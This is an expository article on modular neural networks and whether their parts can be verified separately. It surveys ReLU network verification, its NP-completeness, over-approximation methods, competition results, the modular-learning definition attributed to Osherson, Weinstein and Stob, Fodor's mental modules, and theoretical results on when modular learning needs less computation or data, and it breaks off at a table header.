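# Modular neural networks and the separate verification of their parts

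## Neural networks, learning tasks and what it means to verify a network

A modular neural network is a neural network, or a system of several, made up of modules that each do part of a larger task. Each module has its own inputs and outputs, and an integrating unit turns the modules' outputs into the output of the whole. The usual alternative is a monolithic network, which is trained on the whole task without modules. One reason to use modules is safety. Companies want to put neural networks into aircraft, cars and medical devices, where someone has to show that the networks will not fail badly, and a small part looks easier to check than a large whole. Whether it is easier depends on what a network computes and what checking it involves.

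### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. An image classifier, for example, takes in a few numbers per pixel and outputs a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. The network computes these scores through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. Work on verification mostly deals with the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$.

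Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example of a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three hidden units, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. The output is the first plus the second minus the third. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ equals $x_2$, the network computes $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + x_2$, which is exactly the larger of the two inputs for every pair.

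Engineers set the weights of a useful network by training it rather than by hand. They start from random weights, then repeatedly run the network on examples whose answers they know, measure the error and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. A learning task consists of the inputs, the answers wanted for them and a supply of examples. The goal is generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs outside the training examples, which engineers estimate on a test set held back from training.

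The estimate holds only for inputs of the same kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a network that Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained on German road signs. It labels 96.45% of German test signs correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese ones. The Belgian and Chinese tests included only types of sign that also occur in the German set.

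### Specification, testing, verification, certification

Bollig also gives a second network with the same shape and messier weights, such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Someone who saw only these three results would probably guess that the output is always close to the larger input.

To check a guess like that, one first has to state it as a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For example, a specification might say that for all $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 100, the output lies within 0.25 of the larger input. All three results above satisfy this specification, but the network violates it on other inputs. On (100, 0), the hidden units give 33, 0 and 103, and the output is 107.9, nearly 8 too high.

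Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and gives information about those inputs only. Verification is a mathematical proof that the network meets its specification for every input in a stated set. In practice, verification tools (verifiers) look for an input that breaks the specification, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains. They either find one, such as (100, 0), or prove that none exists.

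Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would have little need for a neural network. For images, researchers therefore prove a narrower property called local robustness. For a photograph that the network correctly labels "cat", the specification requires "cat" to remain the top label whenever each colour value moves up or down by at most a small amount ε. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, an image consists of 3,072 colour values, and a common choice of ε is two brightness steps out of 255. Each value then has about five possible levels, so the number of altered images has more than 2,100 digits. That is too many to test individually, so a proof has to cover them all together.

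Such a proof covers only images close to one photograph, so it gives no assurance about other photographs, fog or a tilted camera. Stronger specifications are possible where the inputs have a physical meaning. For instance, the aerospace company Collins contributed to the competition networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Their specifications have the form "if the sensor readings lie in these ranges, the estimate must lie in that one".

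Certification means that a responsible body accepts a system as safe enough to use. Collins describes assessing a trained network's correctness and robustness as one step towards approval by the aviation authorities, who may also want tests and reviews of how engineers built the system. The research literature also uses the word in another sense. Ladner and colleagues use "certified accuracy" to mean the share of test images for which a verifier has proved the correct label robust, which doesn't involve approval by any authority. One CIFAR-10 network, trained specifically to make proofs easier, had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. On a further 6.58% of the images, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer.

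### Why proof is hard

The bad input (100, 0) can be found systematically by considering which ReLUs are on and which are off. A ReLU that is on passes its sum along, and one that is off outputs zero. Once the states of all the units are fixed, the network computes a single linear formula, whose extremes over a box of inputs are easy to compute. In Bollig's second network, with inputs between 0 and 100, one hidden unit is always on and the other two can be on or off depending on the input, which makes four cases. Both of these units can be off only at the point (0, 0), so three cases remain. In one of them the output is $1.0783x_1 - 0.9511x_2 + 0.07$, and the large error occurs in this case. Going through all the cases also shows that no error in the square exceeds 7.9, which would prove a specification that asked for "within 8".

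With $n$ uncertain units there can be up to $2^n$ cases. ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, uses networks with 300 ReLU units each, so there could be up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. The range of the inputs settles many units in advance and rules out many combinations, but no known method always avoids this exponential growth. Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced an early verifier in *Reluplex* (2017), showed that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but any method that always found one quickly, where one exists, would also quickly solve many notoriously hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions.

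Their proof had a gap because it relied on guessing an input and running the network on it, with no limit on how many digits the input might need. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) closes the gap by instead guessing whether each ReLU is on or off, which leaves only a linear problem that can be solved quickly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-complete even for ReLU networks only four units wide, provided they can be deep.

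All this is about the worst case. The standard ACAS Xu set has 186 questions. The original attempts to answer them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

### Over-approximation

Modern verifiers get this far by computing an over-approximation rather than checking cases one by one. An over-approximation is a set that contains every value the network can produce and possibly others, and finding it takes much less computation than finding the exact set. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the output is $z = y_1 + y_2$. Since $z = 2x_1$, its true range is −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. It puts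 both $y_1$ and $y_2$ between −2 and 2 and ignores the link between them, so it gives $z$ a range of −4 to 4.

If the specification is $z \le 5$, the rough range proves it. If the specification is $z \le 3$, which is also true, the rough range can neither prove nor disprove it, and the verifier has to answer "unknown". A method is sound if it never declares a false specification proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete.

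Verifiers achieve completeness through branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and tries again on each. Cutting the square of inputs into four quarters and repeating the interval calculation on each lowers the upper limit for $z$ to at most 3 in every quarter, which proves $z \le 3$. A verifier can also branch on a single ReLU instead of the inputs, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. The number of branches can grow exponentially, as expected from the NP-completeness result.

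The slack in an over-approximation also tends to grow with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method with interval arithmetic at intermediate points in networks 256 units wide. The final bounds hardly changed with two layers, but moved by up to 5.6 with four and up to 792 with six. The looser bounds were still sound, but at six layers they were probably too loose to be useful.

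### How large the verified networks are

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best guide to what verifiers can do, though its results cover only specific questions about specific networks. A network's parameter count (its number of weights and biases) alone predicts little about whether a verifier will succeed. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of its specifications, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. The same tool settled only 61.5% of the questions about two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than plain ReLU networks, and the organisers of that test had removed the images that a simple method could handle. ACT, a lower-placed tool, reported proofs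 for all 200 transformer questions. Nobody knows the true answers to those questions, and Ladner and colleagues counted ten of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect.

Large language models are transformers too. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). That is about 20,000 times as many as VGGNet16 has and about 40 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers have. It might be fairer to count only the parameters in use at one time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Its active parameters still outnumber VGGNet16's parameters by about 350 to 1.

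The number of possible inputs is another obstacle to verification. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that checking every text up to a given length is infeasible even for modest lengths, and that verification needs sets of inputs with structure it can exploit.

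Results for language models are much narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2's next token stays the same under tiny numerical disturbances. At one disturbance size, the method gave a positive answer for 40% of the samples, but it relied on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment, which is weaker than a proof. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) obtains sound results for models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, but it addresses a different question. It bounds the probability that a model's response to one fixed prompt has a certain property, and each new prompt needs a new calculation.

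### The hope from software engineering

Software engineers can verify a large program by breaking it into components with clear interfaces, proving something about each component, and combining the results into a proof about the whole program. Kern and Teuber propose the same approach for neural networks in *Modular Verification of Neural Networks*. They look for one statement that holds for the early layers and another that holds for the later ones, so that together the two statements imply the specification of the whole network.

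Verifying a network's parts separately can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. A network with 300 uncertain ReLU units has up to about $10^{90}$ cases, while ten parts with 30 units each have up to about a billion cases apiece, or $10^{10}$ in all. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides some experimental support. It reports that tools that check a network's actual program code, including the rounding that most verifiers leave out, did best on single layers and single mathematical functions. On whole networks their success rate fell below 10%, and networks of 64 to 512 units were at the upper limit of what they could handle.

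The sum leaves out the work of finding the statements about the parts. KIT's project description *Modular verification of neural networks*, by the same two researchers, calls writing them by hand nearly impossible, because the numbers that pass between layers mean little to a human reader. In practice, people have sometimes replaced several networks with one to make verification easier. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from a database index built as a tree of small networks, in which the output of one network selects the next. Verifiers could not easily handle that switch, so the benchmark's creators trained a single larger network to replace the tree.

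The hope combines three claims, any of which could hold without the others. The first is that parts are easier to learn. According to *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019), Happel and Murre (1994) argued that a sensible division rules out many unwanted functions in advance and so narrows the search during training. Osherson, Weinstein and Stob had formalized modular learning around 1990. The second claim is that parts are easier to understand, since a fault in a module with one known job should be easier to locate and repair. Amer and Maul caution that people tend to use neural networks on problems they understand poorly. This makes a good division hard to find, which affects both claims. The third claim is that parts are easier to prove correct, which helps with the whole network only if the statements proved about the parts fit together.

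## Modular learning as Osherson, Weinstein and Stob defined it

Daniel Osherson, Scott Weinstein and Michael Stob worked in formal learning theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes as the mathematical study of how an agent should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions. In the mid-1980s Osherson and Weinstein were at MIT and Stob was at Calvin College. In 1986 the three published a textbook, *Systems That Learn*. Their chapter "Modular learning" appeared in Schwartz's *Computational Neuroscience* (1990), a collection of thirty papers that included work on eye movements and high-level vision.

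Later writers credit the chapter with a definition of a modular neural network. Simon Haykin's textbook on neural networks passed it on, and so did Farooq Azam's dissertation, *Biologically Inspired Modular Neural Networks* (2000). The definition is therefore known at second hand, and the original wording may differ or carry conditions that later versions dropped. In the form that came down, a network is modular if its computation splits into two or more modules that work on distinct inputs and do not communicate with each other, and if an integrating unit combines their outputs and sends nothing back to them. In symbols, the whole input $x$ divides into separate pieces $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and the network computes

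$$f(x) = g(m_1(x_1), \dots, m_k(x_k)),$$

where each $m_i$ is a module and $g$ is the integrating unit.

Neither this definition nor Azam's summary of the dissertation mentions verification, though the summary lists accuracy, ease of training and "more user confidence" among the benefits of modular networks. The definition's conditions have consequences for checking the parts separately, but these are inferences, and there is no evidence that Osherson, Weinstein and Stob drew them.

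### Distinct inputs

Giving each module its own inputs reduces the number of cases to check. A network with thirty on-or-off inputs has $2^{30}$ possible input combinations, or about a billion. If three modules take ten inputs each, each has 1,024 combinations, so an engineer could run all 3,072 and have a proof about every module. The integrating unit would still need its own check.

Separate inputs also make the results easier to combine. Interval arithmetic overestimated the range of $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2)$ because both terms depend on the same two inputs. If one module computes $2x_1$ and another $2x_2$, again with inputs between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 4 for their sum. This limit is exact, since the sum reaches 4 when both inputs are 1. When modules share no inputs, treating them separately introduces no impossible combinations of outputs.

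That holds only if the inputs can vary independently. Two cameras on the same car film the same road, so a proof that treats their inputs separately also has to cover pairs of pictures that the cameras would never take together. The proof is still sound, but it may fail to establish something that is true.

Some tasks do not divide this way. Suppose two modules each receive ten on/off inputs, and the network has to decide whether the two groups of inputs are identical. If a module sent fewer than ten on/off values, it would have to send the same message for two different patterns, and the integrating unit could not tell which pattern the module had received. Each module therefore has to pass on everything it received, and the integrating unit has to solve the whole problem. If the network instead had to decide whether the total number of "on" inputs is even, each module could send a single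 value, odd or even, and the integrating unit would only have to compare the two.

In *Modularity in Query-Based Concept Learning*, Caulfield and Seshia (2025) study one of the easiest cases, where the concept to be learned is a Cartesian product. A combination belongs to the concept exactly when each component belongs to its own smaller concept, so the integrating unit only has to check that every module outputs yes.

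### No communication between modules

If a module receives nothing from the others, its output depends only on its own inputs and weights. A verifier can then prove that the module meets its contract without assuming anything about the rest of the network. Engineers can also replace or retrain one module without redoing the proofs about the others.

When modules communicate, one module's contract may have to include an assumption about another, and these assumptions can be circular. Suppose module A copies B's output and module B copies A's. A's contract states that its output is at most 1 if B's is, and B's contract states the same with the roles reversed. Both outputs could be 5 without violating either contract, so the two contracts, though correct, don't limit the pair's outputs.

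The condition covers only what passes between modules while the network runs, so it doesn't make the modules' mistakes independent. Two modules that learned from the same badly labelled examples may well make mistakes on the same inputs, even if they exchange no data.

### Nothing sent back

If the integrating unit sends nothing back to the modules, the computation runs once from the inputs to the output. A verifier can then bound the modules' outputs and check the integrating unit on all values within those bounds, without having to repeat either step.

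Feedback upsets this order, because the range of a module's inputs now depends on its own earlier outputs. Suppose a module receives a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $x$ plus half of the integrating unit's previous output, which the integrating unit then passes on unchanged. Starting from zero, the output is at most 1, then at most 1.5, then 1.75, and so on. Covering every step at once requires a limit that the loop preserves. Here 2 works, because 1 plus half of 2 is again 2. If the module instead added 1.1 times the previous output, no such limit would exist and the output could grow without bound, even though neither part does anything unusual in a single step.

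It is less clear how the condition applies to training. In end-to-end training, the error at the final output determines how every weight in the modules changes, so information flows back through the integrating unit while the network learns. This doesn't affect a proof about the finished network, because its weights are fixed. But if the network is trained further, any module may change, and a verifier would have to prove every contract again. If the modules are trained separately, engineers can leave most of them unchanged.

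### Networks that fit only partly

Consecutive layers of an ordinary network do not meet the definition, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. A pipeline in which one network finds a face in a picture and another identifies it fails for the same reason. The definition is stricter than separate verification requires. Such chains have no loops, so a verifier can still check the parts in order, as Kern and Teuber propose to do with the layers of a single network.

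The definition also excludes networks with feedback, and this exclusion makes more sense. If the loop runs a fixed number of times, say ten, a verifier can still treat the network as a chain of ten copies. But the chain is ten times as deep, and over-approximations tend to get looser with depth.

Experts with a gating network are harder to classify. Usually every expert and the gating network receive the full input, so their inputs are not distinct in the sense of being separate pieces of $x$. The experts would qualify if "distinct" could also mean that different experts handle different examples. On this looser reading, each expert needs to be correct only on the examples that the gating network gives it, but identifying those examples requires a proof about the gating network. Some properties of the experts hold for the whole network without such a proof. For example, if every expert's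 output lies between 0 and 10 and the final output is a weighted average of them, then the final output also lies in that range, whatever the gating network does.

Later authors have often used the term "modular" more loosely. Chen's handbook chapter *Deep and Modular Neural Networks* divides modular networks into "tightly coupled" and "loosely coupled" models. Chen's motivation is the brain, where neurons often connect densely within a group and sparsely between groups, and where different groups respond to different tasks. The modules in such a brain could still exchange many signals, which the strict definition would not allow.

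In an ensemble, several networks receive the same input, each attempts the whole task, and their outputs are combined by a vote or an average. The members do not communicate and receive no feedback from the combined result, so an ensemble fails only the condition that modules have distinct inputs. This failure makes verification a lot of work, because each member is as hard to verify as a monolithic network of the same size, and there are several of them.

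### Combining learners that share their data

In *Aggregating Inductive Expertise* (1986), Osherson, Stob and Weinstein had already studied an arrangement much like an ensemble. They imagined a laboratory in which three scientists examine the same stream of data without consulting each other. Each scientist sends the laboratory's director a theory of where the data come from, and revises it as more data arrive. The director has to turn the three theories into one. As in the later definition, the members work in isolation and information flows only towards the director, but here they share the data and each works on the whole problem.

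A scientist succeeds if their theory eventually stops changing and is correct. Learning theorists call this identification in the limit. Suppose the data are the positive multiples of an unknown number, in any order, and a learner always guesses the largest number that divides everything so far. Given 12, 18, 30 and 8, it guesses 12, 6, 6 and 2. If every multiple eventually appears, the learner is certain to settle on the right number. But it may never be possible to tell that it has settled, so identification in the limit is much weaker than verification.

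A team succeeds if at least two of its three members do, and the director's job is to succeed whenever the team does. The director cannot simply count votes, because two correct scientists may express the same theory in different ways, and no program can always recognise that two descriptions are equivalent. A method that worked for every team would be valuable because it would split each learning problem into a specific part (building a suitable team) and a general part that researchers would have to solve only once.

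Osherson and colleagues proved that no such method exists. In their counterexample, the data contain two descriptions of their own source, A and B, together with some marked items. A is correct if the number of marked items is odd, B is correct if it is even, and both are correct if it is infinite. One scientist always answers A, another always answers B, and the third answers A when the count so far is odd and B when it is even. Two of the three succeed in every case. A director who switches answers with the count never settles if the marked items keep coming, and a director who sticks with A is wrong if the count stops at an even number. No program can direct the scientists successfully on all these sources, even if it can inspect their programs.

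The outcome is much better if the data come from a function, which has exactly one output for each input. The director picks two scientists and stays with them as long as neither changes theory and their theories never give different outputs for the same input. If either condition fails, the director moves to the next pair, cycling through the pairs in turn. Eventually the director stays with two scientists whose theories are stable and compatible. A successful team has at most one member who fails, so at least one of the two must be right, and merging their theories gives the correct function. The director doesn't need to look at the data. Engineers usually train neural networks to compute functions, so this case is the closer comparison, although the theorem assumes an endless supply of error-free data.

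Even for functions, success depends on what the director is allowed to do. A director who must choose one of the three current theories, rather than merge them, fails with some teams. So does a director who works only from the latest theories, without the data or a record of earlier theories. By analogy, an integrating unit that only selects one module's answer may be less capable than one that combines several into a new answer. But selection can make verification easier, because if every module's output is always within some safe range, the selected output is too.

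Osherson and colleagues also asked whether properties of the team members carry over to the director, which is the closest the paper comes to the question of combining guarantees. They call a learner reliable if it never settles on a wrong answer. If all the scientists are reliable, a director who sees only their theories can be reliable too, without losing any ability to combine teams. They call a learner conservative if it keeps its theory until new data contradict it. For some collections of teams whose scientists are all conservative, one director can combine every team, but no conservative director can. Both properties concern how programs learn rather than what a finished network outputs, but the results show that one property shared by every part can carry over to the whole while another does not.

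### Fodor's modules of mind

McClelland (1996) recalls in *Integration of Information* that in the early 1980s, researchers in several fields thought key aspects of cognition came from modules working independently. Noam Chomsky held this view of syntax, and David Marr proposed that the visual system computes the properties of surfaces separately from each of several cues. Osherson wrote a two-page note, *Modularity as an issue for cognitive science* (1981), two years before the philosopher Jerry Fodor published the best-known account, *The Modularity of Mind*.

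Fodor listed nine features of a mental module, including speed, a narrow subject matter and a fixed place in the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, a system counts as modular if it has most of them to an appreciable degree, and the most important is informational encapsulation. An encapsulated system can use only its current input and the information it stores itself. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them.

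Encapsulation has roughly the same effect as requiring that modules not communicate with each other and that the integrating unit send nothing back to them. It limits what can influence a module's output, so a verifier can check the module alone. The drawback, as the illusion shows, is that information elsewhere in the system cannot correct the module's mistake. A network module that transcribes noisy speech would have the same problem if a different module tracked the topic of conversation.

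Critics doubt that human perception is encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth say "ga" while they hear a recording of "ba" report hearing "da", so vision seems to interfere with hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that a single speech module may take in both sounds and lip movements, and that this larger module may be encapsulated. The same reasoning applies to neural networks. Two modules that exchange values violate the strict definition, but the network may satisfy it if we count them as one module, though this leaves a larger module to verify.

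The two ideas differ in other ways. Fodor's modules can share inputs. Two of his examples, colour perception and the analysis of visual shape, depend on the eyes. He also thought modules were largely innate, whereas a neural network's modules acquire their abilities in training.

Fodor thought that perception and language are modular but that the central systems that form beliefs are not, because anything a person knows might be relevant to any belief. The integrating unit in a modular network is somewhat similar, because it is the only part that receives results from every module. The definition credited to Osherson, Weinstein and Stob doesn't limit how large this unit is or what it computes. Taken literally, the definition therefore applies to any monolithic network with two or more inputs, because one can call each input a module that passes its value along unchanged and call everything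 else the integrating unit. These modules have distinct inputs, don't communicate with each other and receive nothing back, but the network is as hard to verify as before. To rule this out, the definition must also require that each module carry out a real subtask and that the integrating unit be simple enough to verify.

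## When learning the parts separately is easier than learning the whole

Learning a task requires computation to find weights that fit the training examples, and it requires enough data, because a network trained on too few examples may do badly on new inputs. Modules can reduce the need for one without reducing the need for the other.

### Finding the weights

Lin and Vitter (1991), in *Complexity Results on Learning by Neural Nets*, studied the computation needed to train networks of threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training means finding weights and thresholds that give the right output on every example. Linear programming, a standard method, does this quickly for a single unit. Lin and Vitter proved that the problem is already NP-complete for two units, where a hidden unit receives all the inputs and the output unit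 receives the same inputs plus the hidden unit's output.

Their proof starts from a geometrical problem that Blum and Rivest had shown to be NP-complete, which is to decide whether two straight cuts through the input space can put all the positive examples in one of the four resulting regions and all the negative examples in the other three. Lin and Vitter add two on/off inputs to the examples so that a two-unit network can fit the extended set exactly when two such cuts exist. A quick way to train the network would therefore also quickly answer the question about cuts.

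As a practical remedy, speech recognition researchers were already training small networks separately, fixing their weights and then training a larger network around them. Lin and Vitter formalized this approach. Their modular architecture is a network without loops in which some units have fixed weights and training must set the rest. Their definition is looser than the one credited to Osherson, Weinstein and Stob because it lets the parts share inputs and feed into each other.

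Training can still be hard when most of a network is fixed. Suppose the positive examples are points in the plane that lie inside at least one of $s$ upright rectangles. Four threshold units can represent a rectangle, one for each side (for example, "$x$ is at least 2"). A fixed unit joins each group of four with "and", and another fixed unit joins the rectangles with "or". The structure is exactly right, so training only has to position the $4s$ sides. Lin and Vitter proved that this is still NP-complete, because it amounts to covering the positive points with as few rectangles as possible.

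The problem becomes tractable if the network may have more rectangles than it needs. A greedy method repeatedly picks the rectangle that contains no negative examples and as many uncovered positive examples as possible. It uses at most about $\ln N + 1$ times the minimum number of rectangles for $N$ examples, or roughly ten times for 10,000 examples. Given enough examples, a network of that size will probably generalise. The same approach works for unions of many other simple concepts, if there is a quick way to learn a single one. The greedy method builds the network one module at a time, but it works only because the engineer knows what kind of concept to look for and allows more modules than the minimum.

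### Needing fewer examples

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, examined the cost in data. If ten evenly spaced points are enough to pin down a function on a line, the same spacing takes 100 points on a square and a billion in nine dimensions. A task escapes this growth if its answer is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few directions. Boopathy and colleagues assume that the function to be learned has the form

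$$y(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j(U_j^\top x).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $m$ numbers, and $U_j^\top x$ is a shorter list of $b$ numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. The function $y_j$ is the subtask of module $j$, and the factor in front keeps the total at a steady size as $k$ grows. The strict definition excludes many such networks because their modules' inputs may overlap, but the integrating unit is very simple, since it only adds.

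To get exact formulas, they treat a network as a linear function of its $p$ parameters. They also assume that the target consists of infinitely many features of decreasing importance, of which the network can represent only the first $p$. For a monolithic network, the share of the target that it misses is

$$(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-m}},$$

where Ω is a constant that they estimated at 1.57 from experiments. With 1,000 parameters, the formula gives a missed share of 48% for $m = 5$ and 89% for $m = 9$. In a modular network $b$ takes the place of $m$, so if each module receives a single number, the missed share is 1.2% however large $m$ is.

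With one output and at least two more examples than parameters, the expected squared error on new inputs works out as

$$c\,(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-m}} \left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $c$ reflects the overall size of the target. The bracket approaches 1 as examples accumulate, so beyond a certain point more data alone doesn't help. The network needs more parameters, and those need more examples in turn. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that a monolithic network needs exponentially more examples as $m$ grows, whereas the number for a modular network doesn't depend on $m$.

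The conclusion about modular networks is slightly too strong, even under the assumptions of its derivation. The derivation requires $p$ to be larger than $mb$, because training also has to find the $mb$ weights in each $U_j$, and $m$ drops out of the error only when the number of examples, $n$, is larger than $p$. So $n$ has to exceed $mb$, which grows in proportion to $m$, though this is still far slower than exponential growth.

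Testing modules separately may save even more data when the aim is to show that a finished system rarely fails. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) considers this for self-driving cars. Suppose an accident happens only if three modules fail at once, each module fails on one input in a million, and a failure in some of the modules makes a failure in the next at most 1.1 times as likely. Then the chance of an accident is at most about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$ per input. By the paper's bound, about 16 million test inputs without a failure would establish the one-in-a-million rates with 95% confidence. Engineers who tested only the whole system would need something like $10^{18}$ inputs to establish such a low accident rate.

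The weak point is the factor of 1.1. If all three modules fail in the same patches of fog, accidents could happen once in a million inputs. Testing the factor directly would mean observing two modules fail together, which happens only about once in $10^{12}$ inputs if the assumption is right. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat near-independence as prior knowledge about the problem, so their argument replaces most of the data with an assumption that is hard to test.

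Savings like these depend on whether the task divides in the assumed way, whether engineers know or can find that division, and whether training gives each module useful feedback about its own subtask.

### When the task does not divide well

If every module needs the whole input, $b$ equals $m$ and modules have no advantage under the formulas of Boopathy and colleagues. Modules also don't help with the earlier example of checking whether two groups of inputs are identical.

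Experts with a gating network need subtasks that differ. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) compares such a system with a single model trained on a mixture of tasks. The modular system is guaranteed to do better if the largest error of any expert on its own task is smaller than the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the tasks' data differ. Differences between tasks make them harder for one model to fit but easier for the gating network to tell apart. If the tasks are nearly alike, the divergence is close to zero and the guarantee no longer applies. A single model might then do better, because it can learn from all the examples.

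A part can even be harder to learn than the whole. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi et al., 2025) describes a two-step computation in which the first step looks up one of $D$ arbitrary on/off values and the second step always outputs 0. Learning the whole task takes no examples, since the answer is always 0, but no method can reliably learn the first step from fewer than $D/2$ examples. The construction is artificial, but designers could create a milder version of the same problem by, for example, requiring a module to identify the make of every parked car when the whole system only needs to avoid hitting them.

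### When nobody knows the division

A division can also fail by being slightly wrong. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), Jarvis, Klein and colleagues worked out how exact the division has to be for linear networks, which have layers but no ReLUs or thresholds. In one of their examples, a network has to output three two-valued properties and a unique tag for each of eight items. The tags have no pattern, so the network has to see all eight items to learn the full task. Three suitable items are enough to learn the properties, which do have a pattern. Three items chosen at random are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. A network that learned the properties separately would therefore probably get them right for all eight items after seeing four.

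Jarvis and colleagues call a mapping systematic if the output properties depend only on the input properties, and the input properties don't affect the output tags. They proved that a monolithic linear network doesn't learn such a mapping from any dataset in the family they studied. The properties and tags are correlated in the training data, and gradient descent, the usual training method, learns them together. Separate hidden layers for the two kinds of output help only partly, because the input tags still influence the output properties. Two modules with completely separate inputs and outputs do learn a systematic mapping. But if the module for properties also has to output even one tag, the network behaves like a monolithic one.

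They also tested the idea on a non-linear network that read three handwritten digits placed side by side. It had to identify each digit and also choose one of 1,000 labels for the whole number, from 0 to 999. When the two tasks shared their layers, the whole-number labels interfered with learning the digits. When each task had its own layers, with half as many filters (pattern detectors), the error on the separate digits was close to zero for both training and test images. The whole-number outputs generalised poorly in both networks.

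Here the researchers knew the right division and built it in. The right division is harder to know for natural images. Jarvis and colleagues describe a module meant to recognise the colour red. If many of its training images contain a Ferrari logo, it may learn to detect the logo instead. They leave open how to find the correct division.

Modular networks don't reliably learn the right way to divide a task on their own. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks generated from known sets of rules. Modular networks that were given the true division of the task performed best in most of the comparisons. Those that had to learn a division through end-to-end training specialised poorly and lost much of the benefit, especially when there were many rules.

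Boopathy and colleagues therefore developed a rule for finding the modules' inputs before the main training starts. For a candidate $U$, the rule builds a matrix $K$ of similarities between the training inputs after $U$ has reduced them to a few numbers, and then computes

$$y^\top K^{-1} y,$$

where $y$ is the list of correct answers. This is the squared size of the weights that a simple model needs to fit the answers exactly. Suppose there are two training inputs with answers 1 and −1. If $U$ makes them look almost the same, with a similarity of 0.99, the value is 200. If $U$ makes them completely dissimilar, it is 2. For two inputs that share the answer 1, the value is about 1 when they look almost the same and 2 when they look dissimilar. A low value therefore means that inputs with similar answers look alike and inputs with different answers don't. The method adjusts $U$ by gradient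 descent to lower the value, repeats this from a new random start for each module, and then trains the whole network in the usual way.

They tested the rule on targets made of sine waves, where each module's function depends on a single number. With the rule, modular networks needed fewer examples than a monolithic network to reach the same error. But modular networks that started from random directions did worse than monolithic ones, so an architecture that matched the task was not enough without a way to find the right directions.

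In a variant of the task, each module receives the distance between the input and some point. With five modules and 1,000 examples, the average test errors were 1.30 for a monolithic network, 0.56 for an ordinary modular network and 0.39 for a modular network using the rule. Boopathy and colleagues describe the rule as significantly better than both alternatives. But there were only five trials, and the standard errors for the two modular methods were 0.14 and 0.10, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

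The results on Compositional CIFAR-10 are more precise. In this task a network receives several CIFAR-10 photographs joined into one long list of numbers and must label each photograph. The table gives the share of correct labels with six photographs. One column is for class combinations that never appeared in training, such as a particular sequence of cats and ships. The other two are for tests after training with and without random noise added to the images.

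| Network | New combinations | No noise | Noise level 3 |
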